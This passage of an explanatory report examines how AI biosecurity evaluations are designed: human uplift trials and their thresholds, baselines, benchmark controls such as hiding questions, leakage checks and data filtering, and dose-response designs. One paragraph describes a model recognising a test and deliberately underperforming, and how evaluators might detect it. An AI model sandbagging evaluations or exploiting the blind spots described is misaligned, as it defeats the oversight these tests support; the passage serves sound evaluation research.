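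Another expert comparison, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, used 33 questions about biological weapons written by staff at the consulting firm Deloitte. In 2024, Anthropic had collected answers from novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field and experts with doctorates in it. The threshold was matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17 of the 33. Anthropic used the model's own answers in place of an "uplifted novice's", which assumes that a novice using the model would do as well as the model alone. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often did worse. On the molecular-biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49.2%.

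### When everyone has the key paper

The exception among the eight sets was a long design task in virology. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For this task, Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the published paper describing the method they needed, and two hours to study it.

The researchers suggest that the uplift was missing because everyone had the paper. Finding the right source is often the hardest part of such a task for a novice, and AI can help a great deal with that. Once everyone has the source, AI can help only with understanding and applying it. One control participant wrote afterwards that AI would have made the work faster but seemed less necessary than on tasks that depend on finding information.

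This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Only about 15 people did the task, and they were not the people who had answered the VCT questions. The models didn't have the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves, and some refused to help. The instructions to participants also left out a required part of the answer, so the researchers dropped three of the ten marking criteria for the last section. People with AI did significantly better on one of the six parts and worse on three others.

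A cleaner test would have four groups, one each with the paper, AI, both, and neither. The table shows invented results that would support the researchers' explanation.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the paper | 20% | 50% | 30 percentage points |
| With the paper | 58% | 58% | 0 |

If AI added 30 points in both rows, the paper would not be the explanation. If AI added nothing in either row, it would be no help on this task.

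Whether evaluators should give participants the paper depends on how hard it is to find. If an ordinary search turns it up within a day, a control group that doesn't find it in a two-hour session will have an unrealistically low base rate. If only specialists know the paper exists, giving it to everyone removes the step where AI is most useful.

### Anthropic's trials and their thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI developers with a human uplift trial. As part of testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

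| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical mistake, meaning that none of the plans would have worked as written.

Anthropic had concluded from an analysis of possible threats that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but Anthropic decided this was too close to rule out a dangerous level of help and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. That was sensible because each group had so few people.

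A more basic problem is that the upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. If scores can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1/p0, where p0 is the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, the highest possible ratio is 4, so even a model that helped everyone to write a perfect plan would have fallen short of the threshold of 5. Ho and Berg noticed this, and pointed out that the system card doesn't give the range of possible scores.

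| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Score needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14% | 25% |
| 12% | 8.3 | 34% | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | 125% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 106% | 190% |

The rows for 12% and 38% show the ends of the card's range of 25% ± 13%. A higher control-group score makes a model appear safer, and at 38% no model could reach even the limit for acceptable risk, so every model would pass.

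The card also gives an alternative to the ratio of 5, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but doesn't define it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the difference between the two scores divided by the score with AI. A ratio of 5 corresponds to exactly 0.8 on this definition, which supports it, though the more natural reading is the plain difference between the scores. With a control score of 25%, even a perfect score with AI gives only 0.75 on either definition, so this threshold was also impossible to reach.

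The mistake probably came from applying a threshold suited to real-world risk to scores for written plans. An untrained person's real-world chance of building a biological weapon is tiny, so it could increase fivefold many times before reaching 100%. A score for a written plan starts much higher, since a novice with a search engine can get some of the steps right. Anthropic describes its text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real attacks and says it adopted a similar threshold to be conservative. With this base rate, the upper threshold was not conservative, although the lower one, which would have required a score of 70%, was still usable.

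Opaque reporting makes such problems hard to find. Ho and Berg studied eight developers' tests and complained that readers could not tell where Anthropic's thresholds came from or what the grading criteria were. They accept that publishing some details could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores is not one of them. They also credited Anthropic with publishing more than its competitors, none of which had stated clear thresholds for individual tests. Overall, they thought existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions because nobody could rule it out.

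### The trials of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had moved from testing novices to testing people with doctorates in biology, and its published threshold for this kind of trial had changed from a ratio to an average number of critical failures. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave such biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 of these failures.

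Six people with only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than twelve people with Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, and ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody in any group produced a complete protocol.

A failure count avoids the ceiling, since zero failures is possible however well the control group does. But the new threshold ignores the control group. If biologists with only the internet had averaged 1.7 failures, a model that added nothing would have met the threshold. The threshold works well for ruling out a danger, because people who still make four critical errors with the model are not close to a working protocol. To show that a model causes a danger, evaluators would also need to require a minimum difference from the control group.

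A second trial for the same model had no control group. Ten biologists spent up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic scenario with the model, and graders had to judge how much it had helped them. The graders found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave significant uplift in chemistry over a control group of non-experts who had only the internet. In one exercise, six teams each designed a strategy to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all the teams that had one. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

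That may be right, but all six teams had the model. The same kinds of team were not tested without it, so nobody knows whether the specialists already had an advantage on this task. Three teams on each side is also very few.

Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took 16 hours. With eight-hour days, the speed-up is 36-fold on the average estimate, 20-fold on the lowest and almost 48-fold on the highest. Graders who have just read a finished strategy may misjudge how long people would need to produce it. Even one or two teams working without AI on a smaller piece of the problem would have helped check the estimates.

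The same outside analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic still relied heavily on a small number of experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The analysis agreed that the model was probably still below the higher of the company's two thresholds, but objected that no independent body had checked the evidence.

### Should older AI models count as part of the baseline?

All of these baselines exclude AI, although most people with an internet connection can now use a chatbot for free. If a developer withheld its newest model, many people would use an older one, so a control group without AI no longer represents what people would do in that case.

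In their influential paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant quantity for open-weight models is marginal risk, the risk that such a model adds to the risk from existing technology, including search engines and closed AI models. They ask researchers to describe the threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the analysis's assumptions. They found that the research available at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

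Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for a single decision about whether to release it. Suppose that 27% of novices succeed at a task with a model that anyone can download, and 28% succeed with the new one. Withholding the new model would reduce the success rate by one percentage point, even if only 10% succeed without AI. It would also deprive everyone else of the new model's benefits.

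The difficulty is that the baseline rises with every release. In the next invented example, 10% of people succeed without AI, and each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.4. A developer has promised to add safeguards if a model at least doubles people's chances of success.

| Model | Success rate | Ratio to the previous row | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | – | – |
| First | 14% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
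| Second | 19.6% | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| Third | 27.4% | 1.4 | 2.74 |
| Fourth | 38.4% | 1.4 | 3.84 |

No model triggers the promise when compared with its predecessor, although people are almost four times as likely to succeed by the fourth release. With the fixed baseline, the third model triggers it. Anthropic's figures from 2025 show the same pattern on a small scale. Using updated grading criteria, Anthropic put the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53 times the control score. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is only about 1.65 times as high, so a baseline that included Sonnet 3.7 would have made the result look far less alarming.

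Competition makes this problem worse. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, because the other would have been available anyway. Yet if neither had released its model, the success rate would have stayed at 10%. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that can't influence its competitors, but a government that can set rules for all of them needs to know the total effect.

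Fixing the baseline's date keeps it from gradually rising. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with what people could achieve using tools available in 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". It is somewhat unclear whether Anthropic counts the chatbots of 2023 as tools, but its control groups have had no AI at all. Counting them would probably make little difference, since RAND found no clear benefit from models of summer 2023.

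Control groups recruited in 2026, however, can't search the internet as it was in 2023. They have newer papers and videos, and many pages that people wrote with AI. Their base rate is probably somewhat higher than it would have been in 2023, so the trials may slightly understate the uplift since then. This problem will grow each year. Evaluators could keep the results of an early control group and reuse the same task, but the task may leak and the graders may change.

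An older AI model belongs in a marginal-risk baseline only if an attacker could use it. A closed model is a poor substitute for a new one if it refuses dangerous requests or its developer has withdrawn it. Attackers could realistically use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, if they can run it or find someone who hosts it.

Researchers can use both baselines by running three groups, one with only the internet, one with the internet and the best freely available model, and one with the internet and the new model. The gap between the second and third groups is the marginal effect of the release, and the gap between the first and third is the total effect of AI. The virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview came close to this design, with one group using the internet alone, one using Claude Opus 4.6 and one using the new model. But Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so the 2.3 fewer critical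 failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6 measure progress at one company rather than what the release would add to the models anyone can download.

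## What serves as a control when the model is tested alone?

A model tested alone has no control group. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. The score may reflect knowledge of the subject, but guessing, clues in the wording, memorised questions or looked-up answers could also have contributed. Evaluators can estimate each contribution by repeating the test with one thing changed and comparing the two scores.

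Much of the evidence comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which anyone can download. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four options. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work, and by mid-2025 the best models had little room left to improve. Ho and Berg took a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but called a high score "highly ambiguous".

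### The chance score

The simplest control is random guessing, which yields 25% on a test with four options. A common correction assumes that the model can answer a fraction *a* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest at random. With *k* options per question, its accuracy is then *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*. This formula closely fit the scores of four language models in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a study on an unrelated subject that varied the number of options from two to ten. A score of 70% with four options gives *a* = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%.

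The chance score on a four-option test can differ from 25%, because test writers don't spread the right answers evenly and some models favour one letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, on which always picking A would score 28.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, picked A 92% of the time and scored 29.2% without seeing the questions. To remove this effect, evaluators can put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and average the scores. A model that chooses by letter alone then scores exactly 25%.

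### Hiding the question

A stricter control shows the model the answer options without the question. The idea comes from research on language inference, where a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the second sentences alone. It was right 69% of the time on the best-known dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. It beat that baseline on six of ten datasets.

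Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% accuracy on the same dataset with a similar method. They found that the people hired to write the second sentences often gave away the answer by using negation or vague wording. Items written by language models contain such clues too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 88% of the time on items written by GPT-4 and 72% of the time on items written by people.

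Current models also do well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a school science test. Some of this success came from superficial clues. One hidden question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

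But Balepur and colleagues argue that the test isn't always at fault when a model answers correctly from the options alone. Besides using shortcuts, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements and inferred the missing question. When a model guessed the missing question on the school science test and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Subtracting the whole options-only score can therefore remove credit for real knowledge as well as for shortcuts.

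### The shortcuts in WMDP

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to the WMDP biology questions. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, 21 points above chance. Three models that were shown only the options scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Their correct answers overlapped on 405 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only about 180, so the clues in the options must be concentrated in certain questions.

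The researchers removed the 405 questions, which left 868. They also made a second version of the test that doesn't list the answer options. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because they excluded 197 that made no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

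| Model | All questions | The 405 solved from options alone | The other 868 | One option at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Removing the 405 questions lowered the scores of all seven models tested by 8 to 10 points. The one-option version lowered them much more and changed the ranking. Tulu overtook Llama, and Gemma's eight-point lead over the researchers' own model disappeared. Shortcuts don't account for the whole drop, because comparing the options is a legitimate way to use partial knowledge.

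Removing the questions that a model can answer from the options alone may not work for long. Ovcharov removed every exam question that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly this way in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's options-only score was 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model that wasn't used to select the questions, still scored 51.5%. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that uses a majority vote of three models because a single model's results are noisy. A vote doesn't help, however, if the model under test is better than all three at finding clues in the options.

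Ovcharov's paper is a single-author preprint about law, and most of the 18 models he tested gained little from the options. He also found no such problem in another legal exam, where the options refer back to numbered statements in the question. But WMDP's options are often complete statements, so the 868 questions may still contain clues that a 2026 model can use. It is safer to repeat the options-only test with the model under evaluation.

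### Leaked questions

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that test leakage can also inflate a score. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen the questions and answers during training. O'Brien and colleagues took this into account when they looked for shortcuts. The training data for one of their three models, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly end in December 2023. That model had the highest options-only score of the three, so leakage probably doesn't explain these scores.

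Evaluators can test for leakage by rewording the questions without changing their meaning. If a model's score falls from 70% to 64%, it may have memorised some of the original wording, or the new wording may be harder. To find out which, evaluators can give both versions to a model whose training ended before the questions were published. If that model also loses six points, memorisation doesn't explain the drop.

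Another option is to write new questions. OpenAI did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), with a test of whether models can find faults in laboratory procedures. The company also blocked models with web access from certain sites, including a public library of laboratory protocols, because a model can look up an answer it never saw in training. Twelve experts with doctorates answered 52 of the questions as a human comparison.

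### A model trained without the hazardous material

The closest thing to a control group is a second model trained the same way but without the hazardous texts. O'Brien and colleagues built such models from scratch. They all had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filtering had up to two stages. In the first, a larger language model extracted 6,178 specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the topics that WMDP covers, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The "strong" filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added a second stage in the final phase, where a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents reviewed the flagged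 ones. It removed only 5.0% of the data in that phase. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 405 questions solved from options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| One option at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

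(For some of these scores, the paper gives slightly different figures in different places, up to 0.8 points apart.)

On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance. The filtered models, which had seen few or none of the relevant papers, scored about 9 points above chance, so only the other 9 points can be due to the removed texts. On the version that presented one option at a time, the filtered models scored close to chance (25%), so nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance there came from the removed texts.

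Filtering lowered scores on the 405 "shortcut" questions by 17 to 24 points, more than on the other 868. If the shortcut questions had tested only the ability to spot clues, removing biology papers should have made little difference. The larger drop supports Balepur and colleagues' argument, because recognising the one true statement among four requires knowledge. Discarding these questions makes the test cleaner but removes some evidence of what the model knows.

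The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed texts in a question-and-answer format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, which they had also filtered. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

A filtered model is a good control only if the filter removes all the hazardous material and nothing else. In tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtered models were therefore also trained without some ordinary biology, which may account for part of the gap between them and the unfiltered models.

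Later research has tried to reduce both kinds of error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole texts, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) deals with the documents a filter misses by adding a training signal that works against learning the unwanted subject, which in its tests is medicine.

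*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs what a model learns from labelled biology texts into a designated set of parameters, which developers can then remove. Biology texts that the labelling missed also mostly affect those parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than data filtering did.

This method could also make the control cheaper, since evaluators could test the same model with and without those parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs were part of a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were much weaker than the leading ones. Training a leading model a second time as a control would cost far more.

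### Harmless questions and weaker models

The MMLU scores in the table above act as a negative control. If filtering had made the models worse at everything, these scores would have fallen too, but they fell by at most 1.7 points. MMLU doesn't match WMDP closely, though, because it includes subjects such as law and history, so O'Brien and colleagues also used high-school and college biology questions.

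An even better match would be harmless biology questions with the same writers, format and difficulty. Difficulty is the hardest to match, but evaluators could give both sets to biology graduates and choose questions so that the graduates do equally well on each. If a model then scores much higher on the hazardous set, it has unusual knowledge of that subject, or the hazardous questions have leaked. If it scores the same on both, its hazardous knowledge is part of a general command of biology, and the model could still be dangerous.

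Other models can also serve as a comparison. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the WMDP scores of CWM, a programming model, with those of three other open-weight models. CWM scored 78.1% in biology, while the others scored 83.2% to 86.4%. In chemistry, CWM scored 64.6% and the others scored 65.9% to 76.5%. This is good evidence that CWM has no more knowledge of these subjects than models people can already download, but it doesn't show how much knowledge any of them has.

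Such comparisons are fair only if all the models have the same tools, as the correction to GPT-6 Astra's biology score showed. Giving a weaker model the same search engine shows how much of a score could come from the tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model connected to a search tool probably offers an attacker limited uplift, because the attacker could use the tool directly.

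### Applying the controls to a score of 70%

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model with a search tool correctly answers 70% of 1,000 hazardous-biology questions, each with four options. The table compares this score with a series of controls. From the fourth comparison on, all models answer reworded questions.

| Control | Model's score | Control's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | 70 points |
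| Guessing | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| The same model with the question hidden | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| The same model with the question hidden, after rewording | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| A weaker model with the same search tool | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| The same model trained without hazardous texts, with the search tool | 64% | 56% | 8 |
| The same model on harmless questions of equal difficulty | 64% | 66% | −2 |

The gap shrinks from 70 points to below zero, yet the model still answers 64% of the reworded questions correctly. Three controls, which are comparing the score with guessing, hiding the questions and rewording them, help estimate how much of the score reflects real ability. After applying them, the evaluators can attribute about 24 points to the model's use of the questions, and probably somewhat more, because part of the options-only score may also reflect knowledge.

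The other controls help explain where that ability comes from. The weaker model's score of 50% suggests that the search tool accounts for much of the score. Given the gap of 8 points, removing hazardous texts from the training data would achieve little as long as the model can search the web, though the gap might be much larger without the tool. The results on the harmless questions suggest that the model is good at biology in general. None of these gaps is the "true" score, and a developer that reported only the gap between hazardous and harmless questions would make a capable model look harmless.

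### Scores that are too low

A test can also miss knowledge that a model has. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, poor prompting or its safeguards. In their standard, they therefore ask developers to report which safeguards were active, how the model was prompted and how the score changed under other conditions.

Refusals are the easiest cause to recognise. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if they count as right, as in OpenAI's adjusted score for GPT-Rosalind-6. Leaving out the refused questions gives 50 out of 70, or 71%, but this assumes the model knows as much about those questions as about the others. Refusals make little difference when they are rare. One of the models compared with CWM refused 1.7% of the chemistry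 questions, so counting them all as correct would have raised its score from 73.3% to 75.0% at most.

Evaluators can prevent refusals by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of asking for a written answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used this method for WMDP chemistry questions, counting whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer. However, this format also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, which may lower its score. In Balepur and colleagues' tests with the full question, reasoning improved most models' scores.

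A positive control can show whether a test can detect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions from summaries of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. This shows that they could understand the questions and were willing to answer, so ignorance best explains their low scores on WMDP.

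The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. These models also had low WMDP scores, but they did badly even with the summary. A model that can't give an answer it has just read may also be unable to give one it learned in training, so its low score is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text confirmed this by quickly restoring the circuit-broken models' hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve.

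Detecting poor prompting requires a different positive control, such as harmless questions in the same format that the model is certain to know. If the model fails these too, the instructions or the scoring are probably at fault. But a positive control can only detect problems that also affect it. Harmless questions can miss refusals, because a model may answer every question about baking but refuse every question about viruses.

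The most difficult case is a model that recognises a test and holds back. Evaluators could put the same questions into an ordinary-looking conversation and see whether the score rises. They could also look for scores below chance. Random guessing would get 10 or fewer right out of 100 four-option questions less than once in a thousand tests, so a score that low suggests that the model can identify the correct answers and is avoiding them.

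But a model can score below chance without any intent to fail. Haiku scored 20.4% on Ovcharov's cleaned exam because he had removed the questions it got right. When he had the wrong options rewritten instead, the options-only score fell to 16.8%. Before concluding that a model is hiding something, evaluators should check whether the choice of questions or the wording of the options could have pushed the score below chance.

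## Does more AI help produce a larger effect?

Most uplift trials compare only two amounts of AI help, none and some. Testing several amounts gives researchers another way to check whether the model causes the AI group's advantage. If it does, people who have a weaker model or can ask fewer questions should usually have a smaller advantage, while many artefacts would stay the same size. Testing several amounts also shows how much help people need before the effect becomes large, which helps developers decide what to restrict.

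### Dose-response in pharmacology and epidemiology

Pharmacologists often use the Hill equation to describe how an effect changes with the dose of a drug. In the terms of an uplift trial, the equation is

E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) × dⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + dⁿ)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the success rate at that dose. E0 is the base rate, the success rate without AI, and Emax is the rate the curve approaches at very high doses. EC50 is the dose that produces half of the largest possible increase. The exponent n, called the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the curve rises around that dose.

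The table applies the equation to an invented task. People succeed 10% of the time without AI and up to 50% of the time with it, and asking the model 20 questions produces half of that increase.

| Questions to the model | Success rate if n = 1 | Success rate if n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 37% | 48% |
| 80 | 42% | 50% |

Going from a tenth of the maximum effect to nine tenths takes 81 times the dose when n = 1, but only three times when n = 4. Many effects rise and then level off, and the equation is a convenient way to describe that, though help from a chatbot may not follow it.

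Researchers can't tell these two curves apart from a trial that tests only 20 questions, because both give 30% at that dose. Testing only one other dose can be seriously misleading. If the steeper curve is correct, researchers who allow 10 questions will measure an uplift of about 2 percentage points and may conclude that the model is harmless, but they would measure 38 points if they allowed 40 questions.

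Drug screening had this problem for years because screens usually tested each molecule at only one concentration. *Quantitative high-throughput screening* (Inglese, Auld and colleagues, 2006) described a method that tests every molecule at several. According to a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, robots prepared 60,793 molecules at seven or more concentrations and exposed them to an enzyme over 30 hours. Screening at one concentration missed more than half of the molecules that the new method identified as active.

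A screen at one concentration can miss a molecule that works only at higher doses. It can also miss one that works at low doses but poisons the cells at high ones, as *High-throughput screening of ALS patient iPSC-derived spinal motor neurons identifies novel compounds* notes. Such screens also often produce false positives, according to the NIH. One erroneous measurement can look like a hit, but measurements at seven concentrations are unlikely to form a smooth curve by chance.

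Epidemiologists use the same idea to judge whether an exposure causes a disease. In *The environment and disease*, Bradford Hill (1965) proposed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal. One was a "biological gradient", in which people with more exposure tend to show a larger effect. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his reasoning about smoking. If another factor explained smokers' lung cancer, it would have to be linked to how much people smoked as well as whether they smoked, and it should be easy to spot.

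Bradford Hill did not intend his considerations as fixed rules, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that his lecture became famous as a checklist. A dose-response gradient makes some alternative explanations less plausible, but how useful it is depends on which explanations remain.

### What can serve as a dose?

In an AI evaluation, the dose can be the amount or the strength of the help. Varying either one tends to change other things too, and researchers have to prevent or measure those changes.

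| Dose | Possible levels | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions allowed | 0, 10, 20 or 30 | People with few questions may write longer, more careful ones. |
| Hours of access | 0, 2 or 8 hours in an eight-hour day | Total working time goes up too, unless everyone works equally long. |
| Capability of the model | No model, an older one or a newer one | The newer model may also write better prose or refuse more often. |
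| Safeguards | On, partly on or off | The model's willingness to answer changes, but its knowledge may not. |
| Hazardous material in training | Removed or left in | The filter may also remove harmless biology. |

The amount of help and the strength of the model may affect results differently. Unlimited questions are of little use if the model can't answer them correctly, while ten questions to an excellent model may be enough. Anthropic's 2025 trial varied the strength of the model, and scores were higher with Claude Opus 4 than with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

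Capability is harder to put on a scale than questions or hours. Researchers can usually say that one model is stronger than another, but not that it is twice the dose. They could use a benchmark score as the scale, though equal steps in score may not mean equal steps in usefulness. One practical advantage of varying capability is that researchers can put a weak and a strong model behind the same interface, so that both groups start with similar expectations. Participants always notice whether they have a chatbot, but they needn't know which model it uses.

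### When people choose their own dose

Chat logs record how much each participant used the model, but comparing heavy users with light users can mislead because participants choose how much to ask, and their reasons may also affect their success. Struggling participants may ask more because they are stuck, while able participants may ask more because they can think of better questions.

Suppose a trial gives a model to 100 weaker and 100 stronger participants, who each ask either 10 or 40 questions. Weaker participants succeed 30% of the time with 10 questions and 40% with 40. Stronger ones succeed 70% of the time with 10 and 80% with 40. The extra questions add 10 percentage points in both groups.

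| Who asks 40 questions | Success among light users | Success among heavy users | Apparent effect of 30 more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 weaker and 20 stronger participants | 62% | 48% | −14 points |
| 20 weaker and 80 stronger participants | 38% | 72% | +34 points |
| 50 weaker and 50 stronger participants | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

A helpful model looks harmful if people who are struggling ask it more questions, and its benefit looks more than three times as large as it is if capable people ask more. Only the last row gives the right answer, and randomly assigning the number of questions would produce that answer on average.

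Researchers can try to correct for ability by comparing people with similar test scores. This works only to the extent that the test measures whatever led people to ask the AI for more help, and it can't account for reasons that arise during the trial, such as a failed experiment.

### Tokens per session in Active Site's trial

In Active Site's laboratory trial, participants in the AI group chose how much to use the AI. The group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Over the eight weeks, some participants used almost no tokens and others used up to 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users were more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes for this analysis.

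Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much participants used the AI and whether they succeeded. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation higher in average tokens per session (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73, p = 0.34). The number of images people uploaded also made no clear difference, with an odds ratio of 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded any. Hong and colleagues concluded that the results are evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. They suggested that participants may have needed better prompting skills than the four-hour course had given them.

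That may be right, but the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion, because the data are about as consistent with a sizeable benefit from heavier use as with none. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture. From that rate, an odds ratio of 1.39 would raise a person's chance of success to 75%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 61% and 86%. At the upper end, one standard deviation of extra use would add 17 percentage points, more than the 13.6-point gap between the AI and control groups.

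Nonverbal reasoning is a kind of positive control here, because it clearly predicted success in the full trial. Within the AI group, its odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.84, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 3.62 and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.075). The AI group was therefore too small to confirm the influence of reasoning. The interval for tokens is just as wide in proportion to its estimate, so the group was also too small to rule out a similar influence of AI use. With this margin of error, the analysis would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of tokens only if the true odds ratio were about 2.6.

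The YouTube results suggest the same caution. Both groups had found YouTube the most helpful resource, yet the number of YouTube searches did not significantly predict success either (odds ratio 1.45, 0.96 to 2.18).

A larger sample would narrow the interval, but participants would still have chosen how much to use the models. Success can also change how much people ask. Participants who succeeded at cell culture could begin producing the virus and might then have had many new questions for the models. If the token count includes those questions, success would have caused some of the heavy use. Participants who gave up might have stopped asking. Hong and colleagues specified most of their subgroup analyses before they knew who was in which group, but they did not specify the usage analysis by then, so that analysis is best treated as exploratory.

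### A weaker and a stronger model

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) treats model capability as the dose. Esvelt had co-written a technical report on a possible biological threat, and he ran a small study before the report became public. The models could not have memorised the report, so leaked answers can't explain a difference between them.

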